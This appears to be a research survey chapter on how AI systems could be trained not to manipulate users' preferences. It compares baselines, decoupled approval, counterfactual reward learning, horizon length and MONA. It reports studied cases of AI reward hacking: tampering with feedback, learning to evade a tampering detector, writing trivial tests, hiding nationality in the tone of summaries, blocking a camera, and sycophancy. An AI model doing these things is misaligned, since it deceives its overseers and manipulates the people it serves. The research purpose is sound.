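In one grid, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Without a penalty, it usually left the sushi alone. A penalty with the starting state as the baseline made its behaviour worse under two of the three distance measures. The agent learned to take the sushi away, because a customer who eats it changes the world irreversibly. Similarly, a platform penalised for departures from Nina's starting preferences could reduce its penalty by hiding her friends' posts about cycling, which would lock in those preferences.

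An inaction baseline avoids this because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. It fails in another grid, where the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline at every later step. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

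The same could happen to Diana. Suppose her AI trainer gets a reward when she finishes a ten-week course, and a penalty for every week in which she is keener on exercise than she would have been without the trainer. Once the course is over, her enthusiasm brings the trainer only penalties, so it can gain by putting her off exercise.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is then penalized once for taking the vase off the belt and gains nothing by putting it back. In the 2018 grids, this stepwise baseline avoided both the sushi problem and the vase problem. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the 2019 penalty, keeping the comparison with a designated baseline action and adjusting the penalty's weight as the system runs.

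However, a stepwise baseline starts each step from the situation the AI has already created, so small changes can accumulate. Suppose Nina's interest rises evenly, by 0.05 a month with the platform and 0.02 a month without it. The platform's influence is the difference, 0.03 a month, which adds up to 0.3 over ten months. A rule that covers only monthly shifts of 0.05 or more would never apply. A penalty equal to the square of each shift would be 0.0009 a month, or 0.009 in total, whereas the penalty for a single jump of 0.3 would be 0.09.

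Some shifts also continue by themselves. If the platform's videos persuade Nina to join a cycling club in the first month, the club's later effect on her becomes part of the next month's baseline. A path-specific objective has the same weakness if it makes a new forecast of her preferences, starting from the present, at every decision.

A designer can catch some of these delayed effects by predicting what would follow each action if the AI then stopped acting. The platform would be penalized for the club's effect when it persuaded Nina to join. But this gives an AI no reason to undo an effect later. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an agent that must open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the predicted breakage when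 it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it gains nothing by closing it. Similarly, an assistant that alarms someone about a symptom to get them to see a doctor would gain nothing by reassuring them after the appointment.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the baseline from the start of the task, which brings back the incentive to return the vase to the belt. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue that an agent should undo effects that were only a means to the task, such as the open door, but not effects that were the point of it, such as the unbroken vase. They conclude that existing baselines allow both kinds of undoing or neither. With preferences, the distinction depends on what the person wanted from the AI. Diana's enthusiasm may be the purpose of having a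 trainer, or only a way to get her through the course.

One workaround, which Flo summarised for the *Alignment Newsletter*, is to restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. The intact vase then becomes part of the baseline. This works only if rewards are rare. A recommender that earns a reward for every click would restart its baseline so often that the baseline would be close to stepwise.

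### Scoring outcomes by natural preferences

A designer can also use a baseline to choose whose preferences score the outcome. Carroll and colleagues call this the natural-shifts objective. It maximises the expected value of

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) · R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ).

At each step, the objective scores the outcome under every set of preferences the person might have had without the AI, and weights each score by how likely those preferences were. The AI cannot change the weights, so it gains nothing by making the person easier to please. Setting ν₂ to 1 and ν₁ to 0 turns the 2022 penalty into a version of this objective that uses a random feed, instead of inaction, as the comparison case.

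The natural-shifts objective can end some cases of lock-in, such as Bob's when he starts out influenced. If the AI left him alone, he would return to his natural state after one step, so the objective uses influenced Bob's scores only for the first step. The best policy is to show him one more conspiracy theory, for 100 points, and then leave him alone, for 10 points a step.

This objective does not help Derek, the reluctant poet. Left alone, he would never write and would never lose his ambition, so his natural preferences are the same as his initial ones, and the assistant's best policy is still to keep him writing. It does not help the clickbait user either, because without clickbait they would never have become disillusioned with it. Diana would have stayed tired, so her trainer never nudges her. According to Carroll and colleagues, an AI with this objective does not help people improve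 beyond their natural development, yet it can still move them away from it.

They also tried a stricter rule, under which preferences must develop exactly as they would if the AI took no action, and the AI maximises real-time reward within that limit. In most of their examples, the best policy under this rule was to do nothing.

### When life without the AI is a poor guide

Suppose a woman has talked to an AI companion every evening for two years and has let her friendships lapse. If the companion's influence is compared with what would happen if it fell silent tonight, the comparison case is a woman in distress. Almost anything the companion does to keep her attached may look harmless by comparison. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar problem with an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing would cause a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

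Running the baseline from the start may not help. Lindner and colleagues point out that if a human hands over control of a moving car, inaction is unsafe from the first moment. Similarly, a lonely user may already have been in difficulty when she first opened the app. If she was doing well, the comparison case is the life she would have had with her old friends and routines. An AI that tried to restore that life could do harm because, as *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) warns, people may have made decisions based on changes that happened long ago.

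A better baseline might be a gradual withdrawal designed by clinicians. Lindner and colleagues think experts could design baselines, but that this would be slow and not always feasible. A clinician-designed baseline would also include a view of how the woman ought to recover, and the AI system's designer might have chosen inaction to avoid taking such a view.

Other AI systems complicate the comparison further. If Nina had not joined her platform, she might have joined a rival that would also have brought her interest to 0.7. Each platform's measured influence is then zero, although without either of them she would have reached only 0.4. The inaction baseline is meant to leave out changes that an AI did not cause, but here it leaves out a change that the two platforms cause together. A regulator could measure their joint influence by using a comparison case with neither platform. That would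 require knowing how people's tastes develop without any such platform, which is hard to observe where nearly everyone uses one.

Life without the AI may also be bad for the person. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) state that a baseline represents what happens by default, not what is safe. Bad outcomes that would have happened anyway do not count as the agent's side effects. Carroll and colleagues note that advertisers and political campaigns already influence people, so an AI that does nothing leaves people exposed to that influence.

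Abuse is a harder case. Suppose a man is gradually persuading his partner that she doesn't want to see her friends, and she would come to prefer isolation if she had no AI assistant. Under the natural-shifts objective, the assistant would evaluate her evenings by that later preference and help her decline invitations. Under a penalty based on inaction, it would be penalized for helping her stay interested in her friends. Her starting preferences would be a better guide, but only if the assistant had learned them before the abuse began.

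There is still a case for inaction. A company whose AI decides which relationships are bad for its users has a lot of power over them, and it will sometimes be wrong. This is a good reason for restraint in a video feed, but a weaker one in a counselling app that the woman opened because she felt isolated.

### Whether a baseline can be neutral

Turner and colleagues observe that each baseline involves its own assumption about how the world comes to be arranged in a useful way. With preferences, these become assumptions about which influences are acceptable, so no baseline is a neutral standard for how a person should develop. Designers who protect a person's starting preferences assume that those preferences deserve protection, whatever produced them. Designers who use an inaction baseline accept whatever would shape the person without the AI, including advertisers and abusers. With a stepwise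 baseline, they also accept the results of the AI's own earlier actions. If they use a random feed, they treat the catalogue as a fair sample of what someone might come to like, while with a trusted policy or a hand-written rule they rely openly on their own judgement.

A baseline used only for measurement does not have to be such a standard. Someone who thinks Nina's friends are a bad influence can still accept that the platform raised her interest by 0.3 compared with having no platform. A designer makes a value judgement when deciding to penalise that increase.

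A company can therefore measure influence against several baselines before it decides which changes to discourage. The platform increased Nina's interest relative to all three of her baselines, so the choice of baseline doesn't affect that conclusion. If her interest had ended at 0.45, the direction of the change would depend on the baseline, and an audit that used only one would miss this.

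## Separating feedback from the action that could corrupt it

Unlike the baselines above, decoupled approval doesn't require the designer to predict how a person would have developed in other circumstances. The person gives feedback as they are now, but the AI learns only from feedback about actions it chose separately from the ones it took. If an action puts the person in a generous mood, the higher score goes to whichever action they are asked about, so the AI gains nothing by improving their mood.

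*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) developed the method for agents that can tamper with their own feedback. One of its motivating examples is a personal assistant that learns to make its user's preferences easier to satisfy, for instance by making the user more inclined to give high ratings.

### One action to take and one to ask about

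The method trains on approval, meaning a person's score for how good an action would be overall, including its later consequences. The AI therefore only has to pick the action with the highest expected approval at each step. In ordinary approval training, the person scores the action that the AI has just taken. Decoupled approval works differently:

1. Draw an action a from the current policy and carry it out.
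2. Independently draw an action k from the same policy, and ask the person how much they approve of k in the situation the AI faced.
3. Use the answer to make k more or less likely in future. The answer gives no credit to a.

Asking for approval before every action would have a similar effect, because an action cannot distort a score that the person has already given. But the AI would have to wait for a person at every step, whereas decoupled approval lets the person answer later.

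Suppose Alice's assistant can either answer her question or flatter her. She would give answering a score of 1 and flattery a score of 0, but flattery puts her in a good mood, which adds 10 to the next score she gives. (The numbers come from a two-action example by Uesato and colleagues.) Under ordinary approval, answering earns 1 and flattering earns 0 + 10 = 10, so the assistant learns to flatter. Under decoupled approval, there are four possible scores:

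| What the assistant did | Score if asked about answering | Score if asked about flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 1 | 0 |
| Flattered | 11 | 10 |

If the assistant flatters her half the time, answering gets an average score of 6 and flattering gets 5. Flattery raises both scores by the same amount, so answering stays one point ahead however often the assistant flatters her.

### Why the distortion cancels

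Let d(k) be the person's undistorted approval of action k, and c(a) the distortion that the action taken adds to any score. One standard training method, the policy gradient, changes the policy at each step in proportion to

[d(k) + c(a)] ∇log π(k),

where π(k) is the probability that the policy chooses k, and ∇log π(k) is the change to the policy's parameters that most increases the log of that probability. The average change is

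E[d(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c(a) ∇log π(k)].

The left-hand term is the change that undistorted feedback would have produced. Because the AI draws a and k independently, the right-hand term splits into E[c(a)] × E[∇log π(k)]. The second of these factors is zero:

E[∇log π(k)] = Σ π(k) ∇log π(k) = Σ ∇π(k) = ∇ Σ π(k) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely. A bonus that is the same whichever action the person scores therefore has no effect on average, though it makes individual updates noisier. Under ordinary approval, k and a are the same action, so the right-hand term does not split, and training favours actions with a large distortion.

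Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action, needs an extra correction. Because the policy changes during training, in some periods the assistant often flatters Alice and often asks about flattery. Her scores are inflated in those periods, which makes flattery look better than it is. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by making larger updates for actions that the policy rarely asks about. They ran each method 100 times on the two-action problem. With the correction, 98% of runs favoured the right action more than 80% of the time. Without it, 15% did, and with ordinary approval none did.

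### Tests in a world with movable feedback

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulated 3D world where an agent's feedback is stored in physical objects. The distance between two blocks records the latest score, so an agent that pushes or carries a block changes the score it receives. Moving one block distorts only the next score, while moving the other distorts every later score too. These changes represent both false ratings and lasting changes in a user's preferences.

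In Uesato and colleagues' main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points is behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the agent does best by gathering the small ones first. Approval came from a neural network that had learned the task with secure rewards and did not penalise tampering. An episode counted as tampering if the recorded score ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

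| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

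The agent with secure rewards gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is a rough measure of accidental tampering. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matched that figure. Farquhar and colleagues note that methods like this make an agent safe only if accidental tampering does little harm.

Much of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from using approval one step at a time, even without decoupling. Agents trained on ordinary approval gathered apples, and picked up or threw a block only when their route took them past one. In another task, Uesato and colleagues used an approval network that they had trained to avoid tampering, and every approval agent tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling.

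Decoupling should therefore matter most when the task brings the agent close to its source of feedback. Kumar and colleagues expect this when an agent has to talk to its supervisor. Uesato and colleagues also randomly generated 1,000 small decision problems with distortions larger than the true rewards. Decoupled approval earned at least 80% of the approver's own return in all of them, while ordinary approval did so in 35%.

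The tampering detector was a neural network that lowered the agent's reward and ended the episode when it detected tampering. It caught every episode with tampering when Uesato and colleagues tested it on a standard agent that had trained without it. But an agent that trained with the detector learned to move the two blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector. Decoupled approval does not depend on recognising tampering, so an agent gains nothing by finding a form of tampering that nobody anticipated.

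### When influence changes the view of particular actions

The cancellation works only if the distortion is the same whichever action the person is asked about. Uesato and colleagues say this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the feedback for queries about themselves. Flattery may raise all of Alice's scores, but converting Bob raises his score for conspiracy theories and lowers his score for being left alone.

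Bob's scores from the earlier example show what can go wrong. Suppose he starts each round in his natural state, and the AI shows him a conspiracy theory with probability p before asking for his approval. His average scores are:

- for being left alone: 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p;
- for being shown conspiracy theories: −100(1 − p) + 100p = −100 + 200p.

Showing Bob conspiracy theories scores higher than leaving him alone when p, the probability that the AI shows them, is above about 35%. If the AI starts by choosing at random, leaving him alone averages −45 and conspiracy theories average 0. Training then raises p, which widens the gap. If the AI starts by showing conspiracy theories only 10% of the time, leaving him alone averages −1 and conspiracy theories average −80, so the AI learns to leave him alone. Ordinary approval would favour conspiracy theories in both cases, because natural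 Bob rates being left alone at 10, while influenced Bob rates conspiracy theories at 100.

Decoupling therefore still helps if the AI rarely influences Bob at first. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a weaker form of their guarantees could hold when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they have not proved it. The protection would be weaker if Bob stayed influenced from one round to the next, because even if the AI rarely influenced anyone new, influenced users could accumulate until they gave most of the feedback. The same calculation applies to Diana, whose scores match Bob's, so a trainer that rarely nudges her at first would learn never to do it.

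The REALab experiments do not test this kind of lasting influence. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their blocks cannot represent a permanent increase in feedback only for particular actions. Real feedback would also be harder to collect than simulated feedback, because people would have to judge actions whose results they had not seen.

To get feedback on a language model's reply, a developer has to show it to someone, and a persuasive reply can change that person's mind while they are rating it. The distortion then comes from k, the reply being rated, so drawing the action a separately does not remove it. Having someone other than the user rate the reply would keep the user's earlier conversations from affecting the feedback, but the reply could still persuade the new rater.

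Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train language models on human preferences, already removes some distortions. Raters choose between two replies, so a good mood that makes both look better does not affect the choice. But the model itself writes the replies that raters compare, and *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how this lets it influence its own training data. Raters' choices also show which reply is better but not why. If a model writes its clearest answers when it also recommends a certain product, raters may choose those answers for their clarity, and training could then reinforce the recommendation too. The paper found that existing techniques for making RLHF more robust could not fully solve the problem without making the replies worse. Decoupling would not obviously solve it either, because the bias is part of the reply being rated.

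### Rigging what an AI learns

Decoupled approval changes which action gets credit for feedback. Another approach is to ensure that an AI cannot steer what it learns about people's preferences. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines when an AI can steer this learning while it is still learning its reward function.

In the paper's main example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to be. The parent's answer becomes the child's reward function. Being a banker is easier and earns a reward of 10, while being a doctor earns 1. Whether the child can steer the answer depends on the child's beliefs about the parents.

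| The child's beliefs | What the choice of parent does | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Nothing, because both would give the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | It can change the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | It decides the answer | Riggable |

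Let h be a complete history of the AI's actions and observations. A learning process uses h to assign probabilities to different reward functions, and e(h) is the average of those functions, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, starting from any point in the history, the expected value of e(h) is the same for every policy the AI could follow, so the AI cannot shift its expected conclusion by choosing how to act.

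Uninfluenceable learning is stricter. Each possible environment μ must come with its own fixed probabilities for the reward functions, so that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over all environments μ.

In an uninfluenceable process, the AI's actions can help it find out which environment it is in, but they cannot change which reward function belongs to that environment. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Some unriggable processes can be influenced, but Armstrong and colleagues prove that each unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward functions, if the set of possible environments is large enough.

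A chess example shows why being unriggable may not be enough. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded when its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward functions, so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. The probability of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

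Riggable learning can make an agent do worse by every reward function it might learn. Suppose a child asks one parent which career to pursue. The mother will say "banker", which would earn the child 10 points, and the father will say "doctor", which would earn 1. Asking the mother loses 1 point under both reward functions, but the child still asks her because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1.

### What people would have said

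Armstrong and colleagues show that using a counterfactual can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an AI has to maximise whatever reward function someone will put in an envelope in an hour's time. The AI can gain by writing the reward function itself. If it instead has to maximise the reward function someone would have written had the AI never been switched on, writing its own no longer helps.

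A counterfactual reward function is meant to keep an AI's actions from influencing the feedback used to score them. The designer chooses a safe policy, and the AI predicts what reward function people's feedback would have produced if the AI had followed that policy. It then uses the predicted function to score its actual behavior. The natural-shifts objective is similar, with inaction as the safe policy. Choosing a safe policy raises the same problems as choosing any other baseline.

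Armstrong and colleagues compared this method with ordinary learning in a small grid. The father is one step from the agent and the mother is two steps away. The agent can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each step costs 0.1. The safe policy is to go straight to the mother, so her answer defines the correct reward function, which is used for the scores below.

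| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Its score | Counterfactual learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer, independently | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the top row, the ordinary learner can already predict the mother's answer, but its reward function changes only once the answer is given. In the middle row, it avoids a question whose answer would lower the reward it expects. As long as it asks nobody, it gives each career a probability of one half, so it values taking the money at 4.9 points on average. Similarly, an assistant might avoid asking Alice whether she is still serious about her diet, because a "yes" would make her harder to satisfy.

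Everitt and colleagues apply the method to their rocks-and-diamonds grid. If the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there, the AI can predict that the user would have set its reward function to favour diamonds. It then gathers diamonds, even if it never visits the user.

### Learning a fixed set of preferences

Direct learning also aims to stop an AI from choosing its own reward function. The AI assumes that the person has a fixed set of intended preferences, θ*, and treats their feedback D as evidence about it. By Bayes' rule,

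P(θ* | D, s, a) ∝ P(D | θ*, s, a) P(θ*),

where s is the situation and a is the AI's action. The AI cannot change θ*, so it can gain only by learning more about it. In Everitt and colleagues' grid, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible to find out what to gather. If it knows that a source is unreliable, it does not learn from it.

The method depends on the likelihood, P(D | θ*, s, a), which gives the probability of each piece of feedback for each possible set of preferences. The AI never observes θ*, so it cannot learn the likelihood from data, and the designer has to supply it. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that Alice wants burgers. It flatters her, and she then approves of a burger. If flattery makes her 90% likely to approve whether or not she wants burgers, her approval is not evidence, and the probability should stay at 20%. But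 a designer who forgot about flattery might assume that she approves 90% of the time if she wants burgers and 10% of the time if she doesn't. The probability would then rise to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%.

Counterfactual reward functions avoid this problem if the AI can learn how people's feedback comes about, and if that process works the same way under the safe policy. These conditions are hard to meet when the feedback comes from people whose views develop over years.

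Both methods also rely on the privacy assumption, so neither would stop an AI from frightening Charlie into drinking more.

### Pressing for answers and ignoring new ones

These two methods stop an AI from gaining by choosing what it learns, but it can still gain by learning faster. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user. In a milder case, an assistant might keep questioning Alice about her diet, or press her to decide before she is ready. Decoupled approval does not create this incentive, because it never credits an action for how the AI later uses what it learned from that action. An assistant trained this way would learn to ask a question only if people approved of asking it.

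The two methods can also ignore a real change of mind. Suppose Alice's assistant tells her that her test results have improved, and she sensibly decides to relax her diet. An assistant with a counterfactual reward function would keep refusing her burgers if the safe policy is to say nothing, because under that policy she would never have heard the news. A direct learner would also keep refusing if its likelihood treats anything she says after talking to the assistant as unreliable. Decoupled approval would accept her decision because it uses her current feedback. For the same reason, it would accept Bob's feedback after he had come to believe a conspiracy theory.

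Letting people correct the learning process is not a simple solution. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to decide a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest making the AI "TI-ignoring", meaning that it plans without considering that its learning process might change, so it has no reason to resist if someone replaces that process. If the assistant kept ignoring Alice's new diet, its developers could then switch it to following her current preferences.

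## Shortening the horizon over which the AI is optimised

Converting Bob to conspiracy theories costs 100 points on the first step and pays off only later. A designer can remove that payoff by shortening the optimisation horizon. The shortest version, the myopic objective, counts a single step:

E[R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)].

A myopic AI leaves natural Bob alone. It has no reason to invest in changing him because it never collects the return.

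A myopic objective removes only the gains that arrive later. Like an AI that updates to current preferences at every step, a myopic AI keeps showing Bob conspiracy theories once he has been influenced, and it never nudges Diana when she is tired.

### Three effects of a longer horizon

Researchers had disagreed about whether short horizons reduce influence. In their 2024 paper on dynamic rewards, Carroll and colleagues trace the disagreement to three separate effects.

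A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes twenty conversations to talk someone out of a friendship, an AI trained on episodes of five conversations can never complete the plan, so training cannot reinforce it. A longer horizon also gives slow influence time to make up for the reward it loses at first, as in Bob's case, where conversion produces a net gain from the third step. But it can also discourage influence, by counting long-term harm in the total reward.

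Together, these effects can make influence the higher-scoring choice only at intermediate horizons. In one of the paper's constructed examples, influencing a person loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving them alone earns 1 point a step. Influence has the lower total at horizons of up to five steps, the higher total from six to fifteen, and the lower total again from sixteen. A designer who tested only horizons of 5 and 20 steps would miss the incentive to influence.

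### When a long horizon guarantees influence

Carroll and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, real-time reward always creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough. The theorem covers a finite process in which every action has a single predictable result and the person has two possible reward functions. The AI can permanently switch the person from the first to the second by taking a particular action in a state it can reach.

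The theorem compares two averages of real-time reward per step over an unlimited future. One is the best the AI can achieve without ever making the switch, and the other is an average it can achieve after switching. If the average after switching is higher by some fixed amount, every optimal policy influences the person at all sufficiently long horizons.

The proof works because reaching the switch takes a limited number of steps and so causes a limited loss, while the gain grows with every later step, as it does for Bob.

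The theorem does not show that every long-horizon system will influence its users, because real people are less predictable than it assumes and few changes in them are permanent. It also does not establish how long the horizon must be for its result to hold, and it does not apply where influence lowers the person's later scores, as clickbait can.

### Clickbait and the short horizon

The clickbait user, who becomes disillusioned after seeing clickbait, is a case where influencing the user increases the AI's reward only in the short term. In an illustration with invented numbers, a trusting user gives 12 points to clickbait and 10 to news. After one piece of clickbait, the user permanently loses trust and gives only 4 points to news and none to more clickbait.

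| What the recommender shows | Total over 1 step | Total over 2 steps | Total over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait first, then news | 12 | 16 | 48 |
| News throughout | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| News, then clickbait on the last step | 12 | 22 | 102 |

In this example, the short horizon causes the harm. A myopic recommender shows clickbait because clickbait gives an immediate reward of 12 and news gives 10. A recommender with a horizon of two or more does better by starting with news.

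The best plan still ends with clickbait, because the loss of trust comes after the last step that counts. Carroll and colleagues find the same pattern in their version. It disappears if the recommender makes a new plan at every step and always looks at least two steps ahead, because the step it takes is then never the last in its plan.

YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that its test succeeded. They warn that a longer horizon could also make it worthwhile for the system to get users addicted, which a one-step system could not plan to do. It is not yet known whether real recommenders discover such strategies.

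### Long horizons hidden in the measure

A system that chooses one item at a time may still be optimised over a long horizon. In 2016, YouTube picked each video by predicting how long the user would go on watching during the whole session, so the number it maximised also depended on what the user watched afterwards.

Carroll and colleagues show that if a company repeats this process, the system ends up with the same policy as full reinforcement learning on the long-term measure, provided its predictions are accurate enough. In each round, the system predicts a long-term measure for each possible item, shows the item with the highest prediction, and retrains on the results. Each round thus measures the outcomes of the latest policy and then improves on that policy, which is a standard way to solve a long-horizon problem. In practice, the two policies will match less closely because predictions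 are less accurate, users change, and platforms filter and reorder what the system picks.

The effective horizon is therefore the period the measure covers, no matter how few steps the algorithm considers. A designer who wants a short horizon has to check whether the score for each step already includes longer-term effects.

### Foresight from an overseer

The training method in *MONA* keeps the short horizon but tries to avoid short-sighted behaviour. An ordinary reinforcement learner chooses the action a that maximises

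r(sᵢ, a) + E[Σ γʲ⁻ⁱ r(sⱼ, aⱼ)], summed from j = i + 1 to T,

where T is the last step and γ is a discount on later rewards. MONA replaces the sum with an overseer's approval:

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a).

The term rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. Training never passes the reward from a later step back to an earlier one. Unlike in decoupled approval, the overseer in MONA evaluates the action the AI actually took.

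In the clickbait example with ten steps to go, an overseer might forecast 90 further points after news and 36 after clickbait. News then scores 100 and clickbait 48, so the AI shows news even though it optimises over only one step.

*MONA* tests the method against ordinary reinforcement learning, with the same rewards for both. In a coding task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a program and then the program itself. It earned a reward if the tests were correct, and more if the program passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. Over ten runs, the models trained with MONA scored lower on their own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests.

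A loan task is closer to manipulation, because text written at one step influences a decision at the next. The model summarised a loan application, and was penalised for mentioning nationality. It then accepted or rejected the application after seeing only the summary. The experimenters built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and its decisions scored higher than they could have without using nationality. Under MONA, the model scored about as high as it could without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its performance.

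The experimenters once mistakenly rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the results hardly changed. The model apparently tended to leave nationality out anyway. This task is therefore better evidence for the effect of a short horizon than for the value of the overseer's approval.

When the experimenters based each summary's approval score on the decision that a frozen model made after reading it, the model being trained again learned to use tone to sway the reader. *MONA* concludes that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not on what it achieves. This is also a reason for caution about feedback given after simulated outcomes.

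### An imperfect overseer

The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then get rewarded for pushing both into the hole. The agent was more likely to block the camera when the horizon was longer. When the experimenters added noise to the overseer's forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but the experimenters could still find a horizon that avoided cheating.

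*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the exact forecasts with learned ones. Two classifiers estimated the probabilities that the agent was doing the intended task and that it was cheating, and the difference between the two probabilities served as approval. The figures for the other two methods come from data released with the original work.

| Training | Cheated | Did the intended task |
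|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The absence of cheating with the learned overseer is weak evidence of safety because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The run also had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the cheating back.

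Even a good overseer limits what the AI can learn. The Go program AlphaGo once made a move that baffled expert players and later proved brilliant. An overseer who could not see its point would not have approved it. *MONA* proves that the method finds the best policy if approval equals the true long-run value of each action, and that it does at least as well as an expert if approval equals the value of continuing as the expert would. Otherwise, it will usually earn less measured reward than ordinary training. The 2025 paper did not recommend the method for the systems of the time because better monitoring seemed enough for them.

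### Persuasion within a single step

As the path test showed, MONA can leave an incentive to influence people within one step. The paper gives the example of sycophancy, since a chatbot can earn approval by matching a user's beliefs in a single reply. It recommends making each step small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and the AI can't do unacceptable harm within it. That may be difficult in conversation, because a single reply can be a long, persuasive essay, and splitting it into sentences would make each part harder to judge.

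The AI can also gain by persuading the overseer that an action will turn out well. If Alice oversees her own assistant, it may get her to approve a burger by telling her that one lapse won't matter. The assistant could also persuade a separate overseer, just as an AI can persuade a rater with its reply.

An honest and accurate overseer can also reward manipulation. Suppose the overseer forecasts the ratings that Bob will actually give over ten steps. Converting him immediately is worth 800 points, while waiting one step before converting him is worth 710. Approval based on these forecasts would lead a MONA-trained AI to convert Bob at once, as a long-horizon AI would. The method protects Bob only if the overseer doesn't count his later enthusiasm as a benefit, so someone still has to decide which of his preferences the forecast should serve.

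### Training for long-term well-being

Some researchers want training to give more weight to distant outcomes. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer at least one opt-in mode of their language models optimised for long-term well-being instead of approval of the next reply. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer each time, but over several weeks such answers can delay an honest look at the relationship, and rating replies one at a time would not detect that harm.

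They suggest asking users about regret, clarity and progress towards their goals days or weeks later, alongside established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Training could use this information in three ways:

- The cheapest is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty or consider another person's view.
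- A model could learn to predict how a conversation will eventually turn out and use the prediction to reward earlier replies.
- The most expensive is to compare whole conversations and prefer those that led to less regret.

The last two approaches reward replies for their distant results, which *MONA* tries to prevent. Predicting the eventual outcome at every turn does not shorten the horizon, for the same reason that YouTube's session-length predictions did not. Scoring each reply for recognised good practice fits *MONA* better, because the reward need not depend on how the reply affected that particular user.

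Both sides distrust immediate approval. They disagree about whether a long-term measure would record the harm an AI does to someone, or whether the AI could improve the measure by changing the person. A longer measure would detect the harm from clickbait, because disillusioned users give lower scores. But if a researcher asks Bob six months after his conversion whether he regrets it, he will say no. Alice, content with her fast food, may also report no regret, although a measure of her health could still reveal the problem.

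A general rating of satisfaction is especially vulnerable to this. Carroll and colleagues describe a person who scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, the person scores everything 20 points higher, so being left alone earns 25 and being influenced earns 20. In both states, the person would rather be left alone. Over ten steps, leaving them alone earns a total of 50, while influencing them until the last step earns 185. An assistant could similarly raise someone's life satisfaction by persuading them to expect less from life.

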